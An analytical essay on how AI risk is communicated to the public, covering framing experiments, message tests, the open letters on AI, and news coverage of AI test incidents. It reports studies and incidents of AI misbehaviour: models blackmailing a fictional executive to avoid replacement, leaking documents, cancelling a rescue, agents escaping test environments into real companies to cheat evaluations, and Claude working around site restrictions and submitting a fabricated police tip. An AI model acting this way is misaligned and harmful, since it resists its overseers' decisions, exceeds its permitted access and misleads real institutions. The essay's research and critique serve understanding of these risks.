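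The case for distraction is probably strongest for funders, who have budgets. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, point out that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. They blame a style of reasoning in which donors multiply the probability of an outcome by the number of people it affects, including people not yet born. Say a donor believes that 10 trillion people could live in the future, and that a project would cut the chance of extinction by one in a million:

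10,000,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000,000 lives

By this calculation, a project that protects 100,000 tenants from biased software can't compete. The participants in the headline experiments had no reason to make this calculation, so the argument could displace other causes at a foundation without affecting the public. Still, a large grant for one cause distracts from another only if the money would otherwise have gone there. Some donors who pay for alignment research might never have paid for work on bias.

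*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a language model to sort the risks mentioned in news coverage of AI, and about 3.5% of them were existential. That is a small share for a subject that supposedly crowds out other risks, though the count gives a front-page story the same weight as a passing remark. The study also predates the warnings of autumn 2026.

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, once accepted the distraction argument. When the Zurich paper appeared, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the fear about policy had not come true either, because campaigners on present harms and campaigners on catastrophe had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

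### One article for AI and one against

Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen tested in *Framing Affects Support for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2025) whether a single article could change people's overall support for AI. In May 2024 they gave some participants a 426-word mock news article on AI's benefits and others a 405-word one on its risks. Both covered the same subjects, including health care, jobs, public safety and education. In the benefits article, AI gave each pupil tailored teaching, while in the risks article pupils might no longer learn to write, and spent more time with devices than with teachers. A control group read only a short definition of AI.

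Compared with the control group, opinions on seven-point scales differed as follows:

| | After the benefits article | After the risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effects on jobs, health care, education and so on | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for further development of AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for federal regulation | no significant effect | +0.21 |
| Agreement that scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI | no significant effect | +0.31 |

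The article on risks lowered support for development almost three times as much as the article on benefits raised it. People may give more weight to bad news, or the article on risks may just have been more persuasive, since Palm and her colleagues tested only one article of each kind. Each article also contained several arguments, so nobody can tell which of them changed people's views.

The comparison with the control group may also be biased. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article and so wasn't screened this way. The final control group had 1,330 people, while the two article groups had 829 and 877. If the groups started out equal, the screening could have removed about a third of those who got an article, and impatient people may have different views of AI. Comparing the two articles with each other avoids this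 problem, because both groups went through the same screening. The difference in support for development between them was 0.24 + 0.67 = 0.91 points, which is large for about two minutes' reading.

An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), found a much smaller effect. Bingaman and colleagues used a single sentence for each side. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read neither sentence, 59% among those who read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and 55% among those who read that it could spell the end of humanity. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. Unlike an article, which gives readers reasons, a single sentence mostly tells them that somebody is hopeful or afraid.

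Good news about AI can reduce support for regulation, although it did not do so among Palm's readers. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment, and the positive messages lowered support for regulation. A reader who learns that AI saves energy has one less reason to regulate it, whereas learning that AI improves medical diagnoses doesn't remove the reasons for regulating facial recognition.

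### Which warnings people find compelling

Campaigners also want to know which warning to use. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They used a technique called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, picked the most and the least compelling, and did this 15 times with different sets. In the simplest form of scoring,

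score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

With these numbers, each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message that people picked as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 600 times would score (1,200 − 600) / 3,500, or about +0.17.

Jobs scored highest on average, and children came next, with the most consistent results. Existential risk scored lowest. The paper's abstract claims that it came last in every demographic group, but the results section shows that it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

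MaxDiff prevents people from calling everything important, which is an advantage over the ratings in the Zurich experiments, but its scores are only relative. People pick one winner and one loser in each question, so the scores average zero and some theme has to come last, even if all 18 messages are excellent. The result shows that people found the extinction messages less compelling than the ones about jobs, but it can't show that the extinction messages had no effect or that they put anybody off.

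Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average would have been zero. Better-worded messages might have helped existential risk too. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, ahead of inequality, so catastrophe itself did not seem to bore people.

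Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find out what would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. But they only asked respondents to choose between messages and didn't measure whether anyone acted. Their focus groups suggest that the winning theme, jobs, might not get people to act. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but they often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position, and they rarely connected the danger with politics.

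The paper openly advocates talking about jobs and children to get the public to demand regulation. Its writers, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, had already settled on those themes after an earlier survey, so they were testing their own advice. But they also take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to rank last.

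Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The test didn't examine any of these explanations. The first is hard to reconcile with the 1983 film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion by showing a nuclear war. They reply that viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which makes the third explanation look more plausible than the first.

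Vividness may also matter. In an experiment described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the kind of victim in a story about AI affected how vivid readers found the story, which in turn affected their concern. Readers apparently found stories about groups more vivid than stories about one identifiable person. But the paper presents this as agreeing with research in which single victims arouse more feeling, so it may have mixed up the two kinds of story.

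### An evening at Harvard

An audience at Harvard University responded more strongly to a warning about extinction. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk there of about 13 minutes, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

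The audience estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The mean is a better guide to the change because people chose from seven ranges, and the researchers counted each range as its midpoint. The median therefore rose 20 points when the middle answer, the 45th of 89, shifted up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and six went down.

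Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. However, respondents reported their prior knowledge only after the event, so someone impressed by Soares might have decided that they hadn't known much before.

The event was almost certainly responsible for the change in some way, because very little else could have changed people's estimates in an hour. But it is hard to say how without a control group, such as people who took the same two surveys but heard a sceptic or a talk on something else. The arguments may have persuaded people, or people may have gone along with the mood of the room or given the answer they thought the organisers hoped for. The survey was anonymous, which makes the last explanation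 less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The audience was also self-selected. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording. People who choose to attend such a talk are probably more willing to listen to it than people who don't. About 180 people attended, and 40 of them answered only the first survey. If unconvinced people tended to leave early, the responses of the 89 who remained would make the talk look more persuasive than it was. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the study, though he and Kestin list most of these weaknesses themselves.

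### Believing, acting and worrying about something else

The Harvard audience took extinction more seriously after hearing about it, while the MaxDiff respondents found it the least compelling theme. Both results can hold, even for the same person. A bus driver who heard Soares might raise her estimate of the risk from 50% to 70%. The Zurich experiments suggest that her worry about self-driving buses might not change. If a campaigner then showed her four leaflets, she might pick the one about jobs, because she knows what losing her job would mean and doesn't know what she could do about extinction.

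Changing a belief, displacing another worry and getting someone to act are different outcomes, and each study measured only some of them at most. A campaign could also win support for rules on AI without convincing people that AI might destroy humanity. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August. In the first round, participants supported six policies, including a compulsory "kill switch" and federal testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe.

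### Outside the experiment

All these studies measured opinions soon after people had read or heard something. The effects may fade within days, and only a second survey of the same people weeks later would show whether they had. Outside a study, people also encounter messages about AI risk repeatedly, as they do human-like language. The Zurich experiments measured only the effect of five additional headlines, because everyone, including the control group, had probably seen similar ones already.

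Outside an experiment, people also hear counterarguments. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, describes a survey of about 570 people. When they read arguments for existential risk together with counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimate of the risk than raised it. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose by an average of 1.3%. The Harvard audience also heard objections and still became more alarmed, but Soares could answer those objections. Speaking last may give an advantage that a one-sided article doesn't reveal. The survey also found that estimates depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, so a change of one or two points is weak evidence.

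Participants in experiments also read things that they would skip at home. Palm and her colleagues excluded people who skimmed, but most people skim most news. The Zurich headlines imitated one newspaper, whereas readers normally choose outlets they trust and ignore the others. These differences probably make the effects in experiments larger than those of a single article in ordinary life.

Real events might have a stronger effect than anything in the 2024 experiments. Participants in Engagious's focus groups turned dials to show their reactions as they listened to scripts. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents had got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Most participants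 had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified by it. Engagious reports that the persuasive effect was sizeable and that participants no longer treated future dangers as implausible. However, it gives no figures for this, had no control group, and also changed other parts of the script, so the story may not explain the whole effect.

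## How test results and incidents become news about hostile machines

The story that horrified those focus groups came from a test. So did the best-known story of an AI system turning on people, in which Anthropic's model Claude threatens to reveal a man's affair unless he lets it keep running. Many people who saw only the headlines could not have known that the man was invented.

### The blackmail study

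The result first appeared in May 2025, in a long document about the behaviour and risks of a new model, Claude Opus 4. A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported a larger experiment on 16 models from several companies. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that could read and send email at a fictional firm. In the main version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. Alex then learned from the emails that the firm was abandoning that goal, that an executive, Kyle Johnson, would replace Alex later that day with a system that had the opposite goal, and that Johnson was having an affair.

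The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model and counted how often it resorted to blackmail. In a second version, Alex had no assigned goal and the replacement had the same priorities, so the only pressure was the replacement itself. Some of the results were:

| Model | Conflicting goal and replacement | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
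| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers took away both the conflict and the threat, no model blackmailed anyone.

The usual summary, that AI will blackmail people to survive, fits Claude Opus 4 much better than GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 resorted to blackmail in 80 runs when it had a goal to protect and in none when it only faced replacement. In another scenario, models could leak secret documents to a rival firm that shared their goal. All 16 models leaked them in at least some runs, although nobody was threatening to replace them. In a scenario that the researchers called extremely contrived, a model could cancel the rescue of an executive trapped in a server room. Seven of the ten models in the published results cancelled it in more than half of the runs.

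The researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and they closed off the models' other options. In the scenario, colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, the rest of the board was out of reach, and his likely successors agreed with him. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, a large improvement but still far too high for an office assistant.

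In one variation, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or in real use. It called the situation real in 21.4% of 500 runs, and blackmailed in 55.1% of those. It called it a test in 64.8%, and blackmailed in 6.5% of those. In the other 13.8% it didn't decide. Anthropic drew attention to the gap between 55.1% and 6.5%, which suggests that artificial tests may understate the danger. But the same figures also give an overall rate:

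0.214 × 55.1% + 0.648 × 6.5% = 16%

Even if every undecided run had ended in blackmail, the total would have been 30%, so a short notice inviting the model to think about its situation apparently prevented most of the blackmail. The researchers warned that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what causes its behaviour, so neither interpretation is certain.

The researchers said that similar results across companies were a sign of "a more fundamental risk" from AI agents. But they also said they knew of no such case in real use, and that nothing in the research suggested models tended to blackmail spontaneously.

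### What the headlines kept

In *Agentic Misalignment*, a blog post that shares the study's title, Willison called the blackmail one of the most entertaining details in the original document and was not surprised that it attracted so much media attention. The headline of an early report in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, does not mention that the engineer was fictional. The article explains that this was a test and gives the blackmail rate at the time, 84%, but it also describes the model as sometimes showing "a mind of its own". Its paragraph on the blackmail leaves out how few alternatives the model had. Fortune (2025) was more careful with the June study and reported Anthropic's point that the researchers had set up the tests to force the model's choice.

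The control condition is the easiest part to leave out of a news story, because it is hardly news that AI does not blackmail anyone when it has no reason to. Without that condition, readers can't tell whether the models were reacting to the situation or would have threatened any executive whose secrets they found.

News stories that portray AI models as villains echo Anthropic's own report, which describes models as willing to "intentionally take potentially harmful actions" and as choosing harm over failure. A reporter who writes that Claude "chose" blackmail is summarising the company's account faithfully.

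The 96% figure is also easy to misread. The chance of blackmail in ordinary use depends on two things:

chance of blackmail = chance that such a situation arises × chance of blackmail when it does

The experiment measured how often an agent in Alex's position attempts blackmail, not how often agents end up in that position. Suppose people give agents 100 million tasks a day, and one in ten million puts an agent in a position like Alex's. That would happen ten times a day and, at 96%, lead to nine or ten attempts at blackmail. If it happens once in a trillion tasks, there would be about one attempt every 30 years. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, and readers can't work it out from a headline about the 96%.

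The study may still have affected opinion, because Anthropic's account of it was part of the alarming text that Hou and colleagues tested.

### Chimps and scheming

In July 2025, *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, criticised this whole line of research and compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and the press was entranced. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented everything that his own chimp, Nim, signed. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

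The critics thought that researchers studying AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, were making similar mistakes: relying on striking anecdotes, often omitting control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results as if models had beliefs and desires. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hires a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lies to him so that he will solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model couldn't.

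Summerfield and colleagues also argued that a test result often sounds frightening because of the cover story. If someone tells a model to recommend one dessert and then mentions that another is better, it may waver between the two. If the conflicting instructions are to finish some maths problems and to shut down, people take the same wavering as evidence that AI resists being switched off. They added that a model that can play any part may not have intentions of its own in the way a word like "willing" suggests, just as a good actor can play a gangster without wanting to hurt anyone.

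The complaint about control conditions doesn't apply to the blackmail study, which had one and produced a clear result. The complaint about contrived scenarios does apply, as the researchers had largely conceded. The comparison with an actor is good for a chatbot telling a story but weaker for an agent, because an agent playing a gangster with a real email account would send a real threat.

Defenders of contrived tests usually say that the tests show what a system can do, not how often it will do it. A crash test likewise doesn't estimate how often drivers crash. In follow-up work from July 2026, Anthropic argued that once researchers identify a particular failure, such as an agent altering records, others can measure it and build safeguards against it. This is a good reason to run the tests, but it doesn't justify reporting the results as if they showed how often AI systems misbehave in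 practice. Summerfield and his colleagues did not reject the tests. They said they wanted better methods because the risk deserved to be taken seriously.

A year later, tests at their own institute became a story of this kind. Liu and Gold reported for CNN that Anthropic's most advanced model had used fake identities to deceive real people during the tests. They called it the latest example of a model "going rogue", although the testers had lowered its guardrails first.

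### Tests that reached real companies

In 2025, people could answer alarm about the blackmail by saying that it was only a test and that Kyle Johnson didn't exist. That answer became weaker in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on 16 July and could tell that an autonomous system was responsible, but not whose it was. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own.

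News outlets framed the event in several ways. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) presents it as a prison break, and the headline goes on to give the models a motive, "in order to cheat on an evaluation". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) uses "rogue", a word also applied to elephants and stock traders that stop behaving as their group expects. *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (Claims Journal, 2026) presents the event as an accident but leaves unclear whose mistake it was.

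"Cheating" is the most informative of these descriptions. It fits Paul Christiano's worry about systems that chase high scores, and it involves neither hatred of people nor a wish to survive. "Rogue" is the vaguest, and it leaves out the company's part in what happened. HCAMag's *OpenAI's AI agents went rogue, hacked a tech startup during testing* has the word in its headline, but in the article Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, says that OpenAI had not made its test environment secure enough and questions whether the test was worth the risk. Aaj News' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* reports that Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue found it "mind-blowing" that it had all happened autonomously, and that Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, complained that there were no real regulations to keep people safe.

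The incident led Anthropic to check its own records. Fortune (2026) reported that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which it had, or about one for every 47,000 runs. The blackmail study could not provide such a rate. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

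Claude therefore hadn't broken out of anything. Its instructions told it that it was in a simulation, so it may have treated real organisations as part of an exercise. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, though it called the behaviour and its effects unacceptable. Virtualization Review (2026) reported this assessment, but under a headline in which Claude "goes rogue". By September, the OpenAI incident had become background in a Straits Times report on a poll about AI, mentioned to explain why people might be worried.

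On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a larger set of cases from its tests and internal work, in which Claude submitted forms it shouldn't have or worked around restrictions on real websites, some of them run by government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic described most of this as persistence, meaning that when Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it looked for another way instead of stopping.

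In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. Claude submitted a tip claiming to recall someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the submission more than two months later, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

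Anthropic judged from the transcript that Claude had been producing sample text, not trying to deceive anyone. The police stressed that Claude had presented fabricated information as though it came from a person with knowledge of a killing. Both descriptions can be true, because the first is about intention and the second is about effect. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, quotes a White House statement about "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government systems, and "fraudulent" usually implies intention. The headlines varied just as much, from Ghaffary's "unintended actions" to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. Engadget's wording may suit some of the cases, but it doesn't accurately describe filling in a tip form.

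These events make it hard to argue that AI systems misbehave only towards imaginary people, but they don't show that the blackmail scenario was realistic. Most of them happened during tests, OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' guardrails, and the reports don't describe a system fighting for its own survival. In nearly every case, the boundary between the test and the outside world failed, and companies are responsible for maintaining that boundary.

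In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that come from developers' decisions about design and release. Readers may therefore notice a false tip to the police but miss an instruction that didn't mention forms.

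### The rest of the news

Hostile machines are a small part of AI news, judging by the 3.5% share for existential risks mentioned earlier. In 2018, researchers at the Reuters Institute in Oxford found that nearly 60% of British news articles on AI were about products, announcements and other industry initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, about twice as many as from universities. Fast and Horvitz (2017) found that AI coverage in *The New York Times* was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic.

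The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed the balance somewhat. Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund (2024) analysed 5,846 articles published on popular English-language news sites in the six months before the launch and the six months after. Coverage increased tenfold, experts and political leaders became more central to it, and journalists linked AI more closely with danger. The articles end in 2023, so the study can't show how the incidents of 2026 changed the news.

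After an incident, only the company whose system caused it has the full transcripts, so reporters at first depend on that company's account. In August 2026 OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the July incident, and Forlini (2026) covered both the findings and what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed. That coverage was better than relying on the company alone, but it came five weeks after the headlines.

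Critics also complain that picture editors illustrate AI with menacing robots, but there are few published counts of how often this happens. For the incidents of summer 2026, *Fortune* used photographs of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Deutsche Welle used OpenAI's logo, and CNN used a phone displaying the name of a Claude model. None of these pictures showed a robot, though one would have suited the word "rogue" better, but a handful of stories is too few to show what editors usually choose.

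### When the machines read the stories

Developers train language models on text from the internet, including novels about murderous computers, research papers on misalignment and articles about Claude's attempt at blackmail. Some researchers suspect that these accounts are partly self-fulfilling because later models learn from them to behave like the machines they describe.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four versions of a small language model. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most material about AI removed, along with fictional villains such as HAL. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a serious choice. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

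The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The added documents covered situations like those in some of the questions but not the rest. The models picked the bad answer this often:

| Training text | Questions like the added documents | Other questions |
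|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

What a model reads about AI clearly affects its answers, but the good examples had a far larger effect than the bad ones. Documents about bad AI raised the rate of bad answers by only six points, from 45% to 51%, and not at all on unfamiliar questions. A model that guessed at random would pick the bad answer 50% of the time, so both figures may partly reflect guessing. After the further training that turns a model into an assistant, the version that had read about bad AI did better than the ordinary one. The effect of the good examples lasted through this training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version that had read them gave the bad answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary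 one.

The experiment can't show that science fiction is to blame, because the filter removed research and ordinary discussion of AI as well as novels. Tice and colleagues also point out that their models were far less capable than the leading ones, and that having a model choose between two answers is a crude measure of how it would act.

Anthropic gave a similar explanation for Claude's behavior in May 2026. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a post on X in which the company traced the blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The explanation itself became news, for example in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). The Next Web (2026) called it, on one reading, the simplest possible explanation: the test resembled stories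 about evil AI, so Claude did what the machines in those stories do.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a technical explanation, attributing the behavior largely to gaps in Anthropic's own safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations, so Claude had hardly any examples of how to behave as an agent with an email account. The paper suggests that in an unfamiliar situation, Claude fell back on what it had absorbed earlier about how AI systems act, most likely from science fiction. This explanation is compatible with the one that blames the internet, but it places responsibility on Anthropic, which knew what was on the internet and didn't train against it.

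Two of their findings support the idea that stories contribute to this behavior. Claude misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as though it had gone further into playing a fictional character. And when the researchers trained a model on fictional stories about admirable AI systems, together with documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. But this drop doesn't show that science fiction caused the blackmail, and nobody has trained a full-sized Claude without science fiction to see whether it would still resort to blackmail.

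Some of the most effective training involved no stories about AI. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on examples of an assistant declining to misbehave, its misconduct across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples included the assistant's ethical reasons, it fell to 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a human faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, produced the same improvement.

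Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. That is real progress, but Haiku 4.5 had practised on very similar scenarios, and it is also the model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Fiction is not much help in explaining the tip, since many stories feature a computer that threatens people to stay alive, but few feature one that fills in a police form because nobody told it not to.

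## Who puts the questions forward and why

Anthropic had an obvious interest in whether people blamed science fiction or its own training for Claude's blackmail. Most people who speak publicly about AI have some stake in which question the public asks, because the question strongly influences which remedy people choose. Asking whether machines will escape control may lead people to fund safety research, while asking who turned down a tenant may lead them to go to court.

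The main groups differ roughly as follows:

| Group | Preferred question | Preferred remedy | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Who can build it responsibly? | Voluntary commitments, and rules they can meet | Sales, investment and permission to continue |
| Safety researchers and campaigners | Can anyone keep control of it? | Pauses, and proof of safety before release | Grants and influence, and survival if they are right |
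| Researchers of present harms | Whom is it hurting now, and who is responsible? | Transparency, liability and a say for those affected | Grants and influence for a neighbouring field |
| Advocates of fast development | What do we lose by waiting? | Few rules, the same in every state | For investors, returns |
| Unions | Who decides how employers use it? | Contracts and labour law | Members' jobs and pay |
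| Religious groups | What should people never hand over? | Moral limits and human responsibility | Authority on moral questions |
| Local groups | Who pays for the data centre next door? | Planning refusals and charges | Power bills, water and land |

Many people belong in two rows. Anthropic's founders run an AI company and worry about controlling AI, and some religious leaders want AI tools quickly. Having an interest also isn't wrong in itself, since a tenant who complains about a landlord has one too. The smaller questions can be easier to answer. The Writers Guild of America, the American screenwriters' union, went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. In under five months, without anyone having to settle whether machines would take over the world, its members had a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI.

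### Three open letters

On 28 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and that governments should impose one if the laboratories wouldn't. More than 1,100 people had signed by that night, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's own count, in *FLI Open Letters*, is 31,810. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

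The letter asked a series of questions beginning "Should we", such as whether to risk losing control of civilisation, whereas "Will AI control us?" calls for a forecast. It insisted that "unelected tech leaders" must not decide the answers. It also shifted the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that their systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard prosecutors must meet in a criminal trial.

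The laboratories didn't pause. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. One Daily Nous reader thought that setting up all the regulators and auditors the letter proposed would take six years rather than six months.

Mitchell had a particular reason to respond. The letter cited a 2021 paper she had written with Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, which called large language models "stochastic parrots" because they string words together by probability, without regard to meaning. The four replied within days through Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. In DAIR (2023), they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and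 AI hype" overshadowed them. They asked about exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media and the concentration of power. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the builders to the systems they build. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for their products' output, and they wanted artists, gig workers and immigrants under digital surveillance to have a say.

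They were a little unfair in claiming that the letter addressed none of these harms, since it asked about machines flooding the news with propaganda and called for liability for harm caused by AI. The two texts propose many of the same remedies. The reply's description of powerful digital minds as "imaginary" has held up worst. Its argument about responsibility has held up much better, as the headlines about "rogue" agents in 2026 showed.

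The second statement, a single sentence released on 30 May 2023, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice such concerns and that the statement was meant to make widely known how many experts shared them. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, but no leader from Meta.

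This sentence replaced the question of whether to stop with the question of how much the danger matters. It proposed no remedy and mentioned no company, so the people building the technology could sign it without changing their plans. Comparing AI with a pandemic also makes it sound like something that happens to everyone, rather than something a few firms chose to make.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, was harder for a chief executive to sign because it calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that people can develop it safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the three company heads who had signed in 2023 did not. The new names included Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti and Susan Rice, who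 was Barack Obama's national security adviser. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from another group's petition. Nearly 65,000 of the total had signed within weeks of the release.

The statement made public consent a condition for developing superintelligence, so the question was now partly who gets to permit it. Supporters described the statement differently. The institute's newsletter announced it under the title *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, while Russell, who had signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

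The institute released a poll with the statement. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Tegmark seems to have reached that figure by counting everyone except the 5% who supported the status quo of unregulated development, presumably including people with no opinion. Still, a large majority, 64%, thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

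### Is doom a sales pitch?

The suspicion that these warnings are advertising dates from the day the extinction statement was published. That day, the Los Angeles Times ran *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), whose headline included the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel had already coined the term "criti-hype" for a related problem. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) explains it as criticism that depends on hype about the technology it attacks and adds to that hype. A critic who warns that software will read and manipulate everyone's emotions has accepted the seller's claim that it can read emotions. The paper's example is the EU's AI Act, whose early drafts concentrated on mass emotional manipulation until campaigners redirected attention to the harm such software was already doing. Vinsel's charge doesn't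 require anyone to be lying, because sincere critics can also spread hype.

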